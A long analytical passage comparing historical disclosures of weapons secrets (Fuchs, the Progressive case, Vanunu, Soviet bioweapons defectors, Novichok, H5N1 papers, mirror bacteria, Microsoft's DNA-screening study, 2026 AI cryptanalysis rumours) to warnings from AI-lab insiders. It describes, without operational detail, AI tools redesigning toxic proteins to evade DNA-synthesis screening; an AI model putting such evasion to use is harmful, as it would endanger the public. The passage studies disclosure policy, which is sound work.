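Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet programme fall between six months and two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports that Fuchs saved it six months to two years, and the Nuclear Museum reports one to two years. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that Fuchs and three other scientists and technicians had together advanced the programme by at least 18 months. Flerov estimated that all the spies together saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).

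| Disclosure | Level | Soviet response | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb, August 1945 | Existence and extent | Crash programme two weeks later | No accepted figure |
| Smyth Report, August 1945 | Method, in outline | Close study and a Russian translation | No accepted figure |
| Fuchs, 1942–49 | Method, in detail | First bomb copied the American design | 6 months to 2 years (History Today); 1 to 2 years (Nuclear Museum) |
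| Spies as a group | Mostly method, in detail | As above | At least 18 months (Joint Committee); 1 to 2 years at most (Flerov) |

The agreement should not inspire too much confidence. Wellerstein thinks the saving is very hard to measure, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves. Beria did not trust the stolen information, and most of the scientists did not know it existed. Some of the people giving estimates also had reputations to protect. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb in the 1990s, the physicists were furious. Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim in *The Khariton version*, though Soviet scientists admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails.

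How much time Fuchs saved the Soviet project also depends on what was holding it up. Suppose Soviet reactors could not have produced enough plutonium before mid-1949. If designing the bomb without his help would have taken until mid-1950, he saved a year. If the designers would have finished by early 1949 without him, he saved no time, because they would still have had to wait for plutonium.

There is good evidence that materials were a bottleneck. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says that an organisation under Groves controlled 97% of the world's known uranium and that the shortage significantly slowed the Soviet project. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reportedly said that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Some historians credit Fuchs with saving the Soviets about as much time.

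American forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without spies. Five days before the Soviet test in 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The agency knew very little about the Soviet programme, so the gap of almost four years between its forecast and the test is not a good measure of how much time spying saved. Kurchatov had originally planned to finish in 1947, so by his own schedule he was two years late.

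### The hydrogen bomb and a misleading leak

Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off a far more powerful fusion reaction. In 1948 the Soviet government set up two groups to study the problem. It gave Fuchs's information to Zeldovich's group but not to the other, which included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1953.

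The American design that Fuchs described did not work. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists kept trying to make it work until early 1954. The physicist Hans Bethe had predicted in 1952 that the information would lead them to fail as the Americans had, but Teller feared that it would help them find the right answer. The Soviet records mostly support Bethe. But the Soviets first became interested in the weapon because of intelligence, and Fuchs had passed on one idea that later proved essential, although neither side saw its importance at the time.

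A public announcement had a quicker effect. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria did nothing. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop one, without revealing how to build it or even showing that anyone could. Within about four weeks Stalin had signed orders to develop a Soviet one.

### The Progressive case

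In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified information. He worked out the design from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories, and he wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

The government asked a federal court to stop the article. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, a rule often called "born secret". The government therefore argued that Morland's use of public sources made no difference, and that even if every fact was available somewhere, putting them together could save another country time. The magazine argued that the information was already public and that the Constitution protected its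 right to print it.

In March Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He recognized that a mistaken ban would restrict free speech, but feared that mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

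In May, while the magazine was appealing, a researcher found reports with detailed information about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. They had been declassified by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of the same design. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The appeal court therefore never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

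The government's lawsuit had also confirmed that Morland was roughly right, which foreign weapons designers could not have been sure of from his article alone. Nobody has publicly traced a foreign hydrogen bomb to the article. A country using it would still have needed a working fission bomb, the right materials and a great deal of engineering. Warren's point about what citizens needed to know was easier to defend than his ban, since Morland could have criticised nuclear policy without explaining the design. But Morland was partly arguing that officials used technical secrecy to avoid scrutiny, which he could not easily prove without showing how much he had found out.

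### Vanunu and Israel's bomb

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, secretly took about 60 photographs there before he left in 1985. The following year he gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London, which had experts question him and check his account. On 5 October 1986 the newspaper reported that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons.

Foreign governments already believed that Israel had the bomb, so Vanunu mainly disclosed the size of its arsenal, which was much larger than most outsiders had thought. He also described how the underground plant at Dimona separated plutonium and made materials for more powerful weapons. This revealed something about Israel's methods, but far less than a country would need to build its own plant.

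Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent persuaded Vanunu to travel from London to Rome, where others drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988, and he served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government continued to restrict his travel and his contact with foreigners.

Vanunu's disclosure gave the world a much better idea of the danger posed by Israel's nuclear arsenal, but its clearest consequences were for Vanunu himself. Israel kept the arsenal and its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has one. No country is known to have built a weapon with his information, though the disclosure may have strengthened the case for building one in neighbouring states.

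### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of this history applies directly to AI. Stalin reacted to Hiroshima much as well-equipped labs reacted to GPT-3, which Cottier found gave them a reason to fund work they could already have attempted. Someone could also apply Flerov's reasoning to an AI lab whose researchers suddenly stopped publishing on one subject.

Insiders may also misjudge how long a rival will need. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect the Soviet bomb later. Groves, who knew the most, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. He understood the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry, but he did not allow for how much Stalin would make civilians sacrifice. An AI researcher who remembers how hard a model was to train could likewise overestimate how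 long a determined competitor will need.

Access to materials is the largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the three and a half years the Manhattan Project took, even though every later country knew it was possible. DeepSeek, by contrast, released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI did. Many AI companies already own large numbers of the chips needed to train frontier models, whereas in 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find its uranium. Chips are still scarce, so a lab that learns a method may have to wait for hardware.

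The difference is even greater when an insider hands over the artefact itself rather than information about it. The British physicist Allan Nunn May gave a Soviet officer small samples of enriched uranium, but the Joint Committee thought the information he supplied was more useful. The samples could be used for research but were far too small to make a bomb. Someone who leaks a model's weights gives away the whole model, and anyone with enough computers can copy and run it. There is therefore little reason to feel reassured by nuclear history about leaked weights.

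The American government also owned the Manhattan Project, so Franck and Szilard had to take their objections to the same government that had paid for the bomb and would decide whether to use it. AI companies mostly own their models, so an employee can take a warning to a government that did not build the system, although it may still want to use it. Publication is harder to control now, however. Breit could restrict what was published about American fission research by persuading a few journal editors, but AI companies can publish on their own websites, and they have commercial reasons both to advertise a capability and to hide how they achieved it.

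The law also differs, because AI has no equivalent of the born-secret rule. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law cover much of what an AI employee knows, and a government can classify its own information, but a dangerous training method does not become a state secret just because someone thinks of it. If Morland had worked out from public sources how to make an AI model break into water plants, the government could not have used the Atomic Energy Act to stop him from publishing it.

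## What happened when insiders and scientists disclosed biological and chemical dangers?

Two Soviet insiders told Western governments about an enormous biological weapons programme. There is no public sign that their warnings helped anyone else build one, but the warnings did not clearly end the programme either. Scientists who made dangerous discoveries have often tried to publish the warning and restrict the details. This failed for bird flu in 2012 but worked for AI-designed proteins in 2025, when the researchers had a way to decide who could see those details.

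### Pasechnik and the private protests

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them. It hid much of this work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in October 1989 while on a business trip to Britain. He told British intelligence how large the programme was and that it was developing genetically engineered pathogens. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) reports that he acted out of disgust and a wish to help stop the work.

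Britain shared this information with the United States, but neither government published it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Soviet documents to trace what happened next. When President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that December, he did not raise the subject. The two leaders had other urgent matters to discuss, including the future of Germany, and Gorbachev was losing power at home.

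In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information about biological weapons with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict years of denials, and the foreign ministry backed down. In May the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in private. The next day the official in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told the Americans, "We have no biological weapons."

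Because the protests were private, Soviet leaders could go on lying with few consequences. Publicity might have helped the officials who wanted more openness, but it might also have humiliated Gorbachev and strengthened the generals at a time when the West needed his cooperation on Germany and nuclear arms.

Private pressure got inspectors into four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, but the negotiations had taken so long that the Soviets had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. They closed off plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine and said some milling machines were for grinding salt. But the inspectors knew what to look for because of Pasechnik, and they left more suspicious than they had arrived.

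### What Alibek added

Ken Alibek had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief since 1988, so he knew more about the whole organisation than Pasechnik did. He had also taken part in the visits for the Soviet side. After he defected to the United States in 1992, he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed and had banned it in April 1992. That August the British foreign secretary and a senior American official wrote privately to Moscow that parts of it were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Urban obtained a copy of the letter and published some of it the following January, along with Pasechnik's first interview. The British press had not named Pasechnik before, although he had defected more than three years earlier.

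Russia agreed in September 1992 to further visits, but insisted on inspecting Western sites in return. When Russian inspectors visited two Pfizer sites in 1994, American drug companies feared losing trade secrets. The companies' hostility contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a system for checking compliance with the 1972 treaty. The visits to Russia had stopped by then, and inspectors never got into the military laboratories.

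Alibek first testified publicly to Congress in May 1998, six years after he defected. In his statement, Alibek (1998), *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, he said that Biopreparat had employed more than half of the programme's staff. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he described more than forty sites but wrote that most of what he had told American officials had never become public. In the terms used for AI disclosures, the public learned about the programme's existence and extent, while the government kept most of the method secret.

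This division seems to have worked reasonably well. The defectors gave Western governments enough detail to challenge Soviet denials and plan inspections, and no country is known to have used their later public statements to build a weapon. A greater danger came from the programme's thousands of other scientists, who knew the methods and might have sold them when their institutes ran out of money. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* argues that the United States needed to do more about this threat. The defections had revealed how many institutes there were, and the United States could hardly have planned for the threat without knowing that.

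The warnings were less successful at ending the programme. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to claiming that the work had been purely defensive. Almost everything the public knows about the programme comes from people who worked in its civilian part. Even senior managers there lacked the clearance to learn how political leaders made the main decisions, and Pasechnik learned only after defecting that his work broke a treaty. An insider at an AI lab may similarly know a lot about one model but little about what the company's leaders intend to do with it.

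By 2007 Alibek was warning that a biological attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people while raising money for a factory whose drugs he hoped to sell to the American government's emergency stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). He may have been sincere, but outsiders could do little to check how much of his alarm came from secret knowledge and how much from his business plans.

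### Mirzayanov and the Novichok agents

Vil Mirzayanov worked at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons. His wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that even saying where he worked would have revealed a state secret. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had secretly developed a new class of nerve agents, which became known as Novichok. Russia was then negotiating an international ban on chemical weapons.

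*A book review* (2010) of his memoir gives his main motives as the environment and the health of Russians exposed to toxic chemicals. He had seen the evidence himself, because his job had included taking samples outside test sites. Because the weapons and their dangers were secret, Russians living near these sites could not protect themselves, and other governments could not negotiate about the weapons.

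Going public also carried a risk, because the article revealed to every government that chemists had improved on the known nerve agents, which might have encouraged some to look for the improvement. But the article did not explain how to make the agents, and another Russian newspaper had published much of the information a year earlier, according to Akarinohon's *Vil Mirzayanov*, an encyclopedia entry.

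Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 for revealing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994 after international pressure, according to The Citizen. Proekt points out that Russia insists Novichok does not exist, although it prosecuted the man who revealed it. As in the *Progressive* case, the attempt to punish the disclosure confirmed to foreign experts that it was broadly true.

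The warning did not change the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993. The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but inspectors concentrate on the chemicals in its published lists. Mirzayanov argued in Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’* that the Novichok agents were not on those lists because Russia had kept them secret.

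In 2008 he went much further and printed the chemical structures of several of the agents in his self-published memoir, *State Secrets*. The case for publishing them was that inspectors cannot monitor a chemical they cannot identify, doctors may not recognise its effects, and 16 years of general warnings had not put the agents on the lists. But a skilled chemist who sees a structure knows what to try to make, and nobody can withdraw it from a printed book.

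The governments that most needed the structures may already have had them. German media reported in 2018 that German intelligence had obtained a sample in the 1990s and told close allies, including Britain and the United States, what it contained. In 2009 the State Department told American diplomats not to start conversations about the book, apparently to avoid drawing attention to it. In 2013 scientific advisers to the organisation that enforces the convention still said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

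Member states finally added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019 because someone had used one in Salisbury in 2018 to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and had accidentally caused a British woman's death. Britain blamed the Russian state, which would have known about the agents without the book. A Novichok-type poison had also killed a Russian banker in 1995, 13 years before the book came out.

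There is therefore no public evidence that the structures helped an attacker, though a government or criminal group that used them would have reason to hide it. The book helped Russia deny responsibility, because Russian officials could argue that any country might have made the poison from a published formula. Mirzayanov came to recognise this, and Akarinohon quotes his worry that the Russians "could make me guilty!"

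Mirzayanov's 1992 disclosure is much easier to defend than his 2008 one. People near the test sites had an interest in knowing that the weapons existed, but they had no use for the chemical structures. He could have offered those only to treaty inspectors and poison laboratories, and said publicly that he had done so. The inspectors might not have acted, though, since they did little even when the structures were published in a book.

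### How Western alarm reached al-Qaeda

The clearest evidence that a general warning can give an enemy an idea is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, sent to Muhammad Atif, its military chief, on 15 April 1999. The message was on a computer that belonged to Atif, who died in an American airstrike in Afghanistan in November 2001. In it, al-Zawahiri wrote about a book he had been reading on biological and chemical weapons.

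The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message, in which al-Zawahiri wrote that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He added that the enemy had repeatedly expressed concern about how simple they would be to make. The two men started a programme the following month, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000.

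American officials had been giving such warnings for several years. In 1997 the defence secretary held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city. Alibek testified about biological terrorism 11 months before al-Zawahiri's message. Al-Zawahiri named neither man, so nobody can say which warning he had in mind or whether one fewer would have made a difference.

The message also exaggerates how much al-Qaeda's enemies influenced it. Harmouch (2026) stresses that the group's leaders had wanted weapons of mass destruction for years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Western alarm may have directed that ambition towards weapons that looked cheap and easy, but it probably did not create it.

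Al-Qaeda recruited Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a degree in biology, who spent several months trying to set up a biological weapons laboratory in Kandahar. The American invasion in late 2001 ended the work, and Malaysian authorities arrested him that December. A presidential commission later found that the programme had got further than American intelligence had realised, but there is no good public evidence that al-Qaeda ever had a biological weapon or a strain suitable for one.

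Lewis and colleagues found an earlier example. Japan learned from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons, that Western powers thought such weapons could be useful, and this inspired it to develop its own. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, so this attention hazard led to deaths, although Japan might have had the same idea without the treaty.

Al-Zawahiri seems to have been attracted more by the claim that the weapons were simple to make than by the news that they existed. An AI warning can include the same kind of claim. For example, an engineer might show regulators why a problem is urgent by telling them that a model breaks into water plants and that the person running it needed no security training. The fact that no training was needed is also what would interest an attacker with a small budget.

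### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but 454 of the 860 laboratory-confirmed cases by early 2018 were fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go unnoticed. The virus has not caused a pandemic because it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, separately showed that modified versions could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

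The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could ever cause a human pandemic, which some virologists doubted. If it could, health agencies would have more reason to prepare vaccines, and they could watch wild and farmed birds for the changes that the experiments had identified.

After both groups submitted papers, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never before asked journals to withhold results. *Science* and *Nature* were willing to consider leaving out the details if the government found a way to share them with researchers who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

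On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Board members had also heard more about how the findings could help surveillance. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to produce the result it wanted.

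The board had another reason to change its mind, which was that nobody had found a practical way to share the details selectively:

- Health agencies and laboratories in many countries had a plausible need for the information, including countries with poor relations with the United States. Nobody had the authority to decide which of them could be trusted.
- American export controls exempted research that scientists published openly, but could apply to research they shared only with selected foreigners. Restricting the papers would therefore have made it harder to send them to the people who most needed them.
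- The government could have classified future research, but it had funded these experiments as open science, and one of the laboratories was in Europe.
- Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta, and reviewers, officials and colleagues had copies of the manuscripts.

Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February had reached a similar conclusion, favouring publication of both papers in full after a delay. The Dutch government still made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his final version to *Science*. Both papers were published by the end of June.

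The votes decided what would happen to the papers but didn't settle whether the board had been right. Lewis and colleagues count nature among the threats in this case. Publishing the details helps someone who wants to start a pandemic, while withholding them makes it harder to spot a virus that is naturally evolving the ability to cause one. How much publication helped surveillance depends on whether laboratories could sequence samples quickly enough to act on the results, and in 2012 those in many countries with infected poultry could not.

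Debating publication so late was worse than either publishing or withholding the results. Lewis and colleagues argue that a public dispute over whether to release information draws attention to it and shows malicious people which approaches experts fear most. The US government could have discussed publication with the researchers before funding the experiments, when no dangerous result existed and nobody had a career-making paper to lose.

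### A toxin that was less dangerous than it looked

Withholding details can also stop other scientists from finding a mistake. In 2013 American researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they kept the genetic sequence out of public databases until someone developed a treatment.

Lewis and colleagues point out that this precaution also restricted who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the first papers had suggested and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Until then, one group had controlled the evidence, and doctors and governments had believed there was no treatment.

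The same thing could happen to an AI warning. If the engineer described the break-in but not the replica plant, outside experts could not find out that the replica had weaker security than a real plant. Someone besides the person giving the warning needs to see the evidence, even if the public does not.

Lewis and colleagues don't conclude from this that openness is always better. They would require a stronger reason to publish the result of a 2001 Australian experiment, in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, than to publish the toxin sequence. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result suggested that someone might be able to make smallpox resist vaccination too. Supporters of publication said that it warned other laboratories against doing something similar by accident, and it did prompt work on drugs that could treat smallpox if a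 vaccine failed. But a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, whereas earlier weapons programmes had struggled to kill large numbers of people even with very lethal toxins.

They also suggest asking how much of the whole problem a piece of information solves. A result that leaves many other hard steps is less dangerous than one that removes the hardest. The hardest step is often acquiring practical skill, which scientists learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. In uncertain cases they advise caution, since underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it, but they also advise valuing any information that reduces the uncertainty, as the toxin's sequence did.

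### Warning about mirror life before anyone could make it

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would often fail to recognise these bacteria, so that they could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with few natural predators to keep them in check.

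The scientists estimated that making a mirror cell would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards mirror cells themselves. They wrote that they had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk but had become deeply concerned. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work, but they did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

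The scientists published their warning, despite the risk of advertising a possible weapon, because mirror cells were still a long way off and governments and scientists had a chance to prevent the danger instead of reacting to it. They also released a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could test the argument. General secrecy would have protected very little in this case, because scientists had discussed mirror cells openly for years and the people most likely to make one were well-meaning researchers who thought it would be harmless. A private warning could have reached the few groups then working on mirror cells, but not a student who might start in 2030.

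An attacker also had little immediate use for the article. Nobody could have used it to build a weapon within a year or two, and a government working for a decade would have needed to solve the same scientific problems as everyone else. But a state might still remember the idea when the technology becomes easier. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by what people could do with it later as well as now, and by that standard the warning was riskier than it looked in 2024.

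Scientists held public meetings on mirror life in Paris and Manchester the following year. Some researchers thought the danger too speculative, or worried that restrictions would spread to useful work. They could raise these objections because the scientists who gave the warning had published their reasoning, and the delay did little harm because no laboratory was close to creating mirror life. Employees of AI labs seldom have so much time. The warnings of 2026, for example, concerned models that companies had already built.

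### AI-designed proteins and a patch for DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for the genes of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening missed them. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that virtually all of the redesigned sequences in an early test got past four suppliers' screening software. At the workshop, an American biosecurity official told the researchers, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

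Horvitz and Wittmann treated the problem like an unpatched software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says they worked confidentially for ten months with the suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They generated difficult sequences, the suppliers changed their software, and the researchers tested it again. The researchers waited to publish until suppliers had widely adopted the changes.

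The final study covered more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins. After the patch, the screening tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that software predicted were most likely to keep working. This was a large improvement, but about 3% still got through, and the patch has no effect if a company does not screen its orders. The predictions could also be wrong in either direction, because nobody had made the proteins to test whether they were toxic.

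That last gap was deliberate. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) advises researchers to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, and notes that making a controlled toxin could be a crime even if the aim is to improve screening. Horvitz and Wittmann could show the suppliers that their software had a hole without finding out how much damage someone could do by exploiting it.

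Publishing the work was harder than patching the software. Some of the government agencies and experts the researchers consulted wanted full transparency so that others could repeat and extend the work, but some wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the study covered on Horvitz's page *The Paraphrase Project*, appeared in October 2025. It publicly described the flaw, how the researchers had tested it and how well the patch worked. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers based on how dangerous they are. Scientists who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. An expert committee reviews each request,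 and successful applicants sign an agreement that can forbid them to share the material. The arrangement also covers what happens if the material stops being dangerous or IBBIS closes, and Microsoft gave the organisation an endowment to keep it running.

According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted tiered access to manage an information hazard. Several problems that had prevented selective sharing in 2012 were smaller this time.

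| | Bird flu papers, 2012 | Protein-screening paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed the details | Health agencies and flu laboratories in many countries | A few DNA suppliers at first, then interested researchers |
| Who would decide on access | No organisation had this job | An expert committee at IBBIS |
| How far the details had spread | A conference talk and many copies of the manuscripts | A confidential group |
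| Whether a fix could come first | No, only better surveillance and preparation | Yes, a software patch |

The patch may be the most important difference, because it makes this case more like a software flaw than a virus. By the time the paper appeared, an attacker who read it would mainly have learned about a weakness that most suppliers had already reduced. The bird flu researchers had no similar fix to distribute before they published.

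Tiered access also depends on people using it honestly. The committee can check an applicant's identity and employer more easily than their intentions, and one approved scientist could leak a file, which cannot be undone. If the committee is too strict, it may exclude capable researchers at less famous institutions, and the field would lose some of the checking that would have exposed the botulinum mistake sooner.

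NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the design tools themselves, in which developers would check that users are legitimate and set levels of access according to each tool's risk. This would also give the people running a tool a basis for overseeing its use. But Horvitz and Wittmann used open-source software, and developers cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded, even if they restrict future tools.

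## Can a warning work without the dangerous details?

A warning can leave out the dangerous details and still get people to act if they trust its source and the remedy does not depend on those details. Keeping the details secret afterwards is harder. In December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, but did not say which kind of encryption. By that evening, an outside expert had made a plausible guess based on the advice that came with the warning.

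### How the RSA rumour grew

Websites, banks and messaging services rely on public-key cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. RSA is based on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and some newer methods are based on elliptic curves. A powerful enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but governments and companies have started moving to "post-quantum" methods that should resist one. Many of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

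By the summer of 2026, AI was finding new attacks on cryptography. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two that Anthropic published in July, one against the HAWK signature scheme and the other against a weakened version of the AES cipher. In October, people began to speculate that the labs had found more than they were publishing. *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026) traces how this speculation grew through anonymous posts into claims that a lab had broken RSA.

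On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a well-known quantum computing theorist, wrote on his blog that the labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he predicted some of the new algorithms would break systems in use. Aaronson trusted what he had heard but had not seen the work.

Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote *Every call* as a phone conversation with a financial newsletter writer who wants to know which cryptocurrencies to sell and keeps missing the distinction between what Aaronson knows and what he has only heard. He had specific information that a theoretical breakthrough was coming and that it posed no imminent danger to any system in use. He had also heard "endless rumors" of something worse, which he took seriously but could not confirm.

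Many real readers missed it too. That weekend Elon Musk said he was hearing that a lab might have cracked RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA. On Monday 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency said its experts were reviewing the claim. Futurism's headline presented this as a warning from the agency that RSA might have been cracked, but the article, Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026), describes only a review.

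Meanwhile 21 cryptographers from universities and companies had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported the launch on 29 November and noted no public evidence of a practical break. But the group's website already had an empty page for a "forthcoming statement", and an Anthropic engineer had shared the link, which gave people more to speculate about.

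Hundreds of people on social media attacked Aaronson as a rumour-monger, and one demanded that his university fire him. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) replied that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him directly. Anyone who knows a secret can face this problem, because people who normally get honest answers from them can infer a good deal from a sudden "no comment". Companies face it too. When someone claimed as a joke on 4 December that there was a proof that ordinary computers could match quantum ones, OpenAI's Mark Chen flatly denied it. Each time a company denies a false rumour, people will read more into its silence about a true one.

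### Anthropic's lattice papers

On the evening of 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice methods, and none of the four concerns RSA.

The attack was a major theoretical advance with no immediate practical use. It beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For example, if an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n, the new method is faster only for sizes above 1,009, and at a size of 500 it is far slower. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that CIRG estimated Anthropic's attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations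 even against the weakest versions of the standards. The group expected researchers to improve the attack but could not say whether it would ever become practical.

Aaronson could not see why Anthropic had not published the paper when the rumours began, since the paper was not dangerous. Publishing it then would probably have prevented some of the false claims about RSA. But Anthropic had first shown drafts to the cryptographers and the US government, so an independent assessment came out on the same evening as the papers. Without that assessment, readers would have had to judge for themselves whether an attack on the new standards was an emergency.

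For a day or two the affair looked like a false alarm. On 1 December Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, condemned the "irresponsible rumor mongering".

### The warning of 2 December

The next day, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

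Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the advice to move to post-quantum methods as soon as possible. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet."

At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. According to press reports cited by Mowshowitz, they meant other, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the American standards agency, did not clear this up. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that its statement of 3 December expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, which nobody had questioned that day, and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

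The NSA's accompanying guidance was much more specific than the warning. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. Operators who could not upgrade yet could use larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

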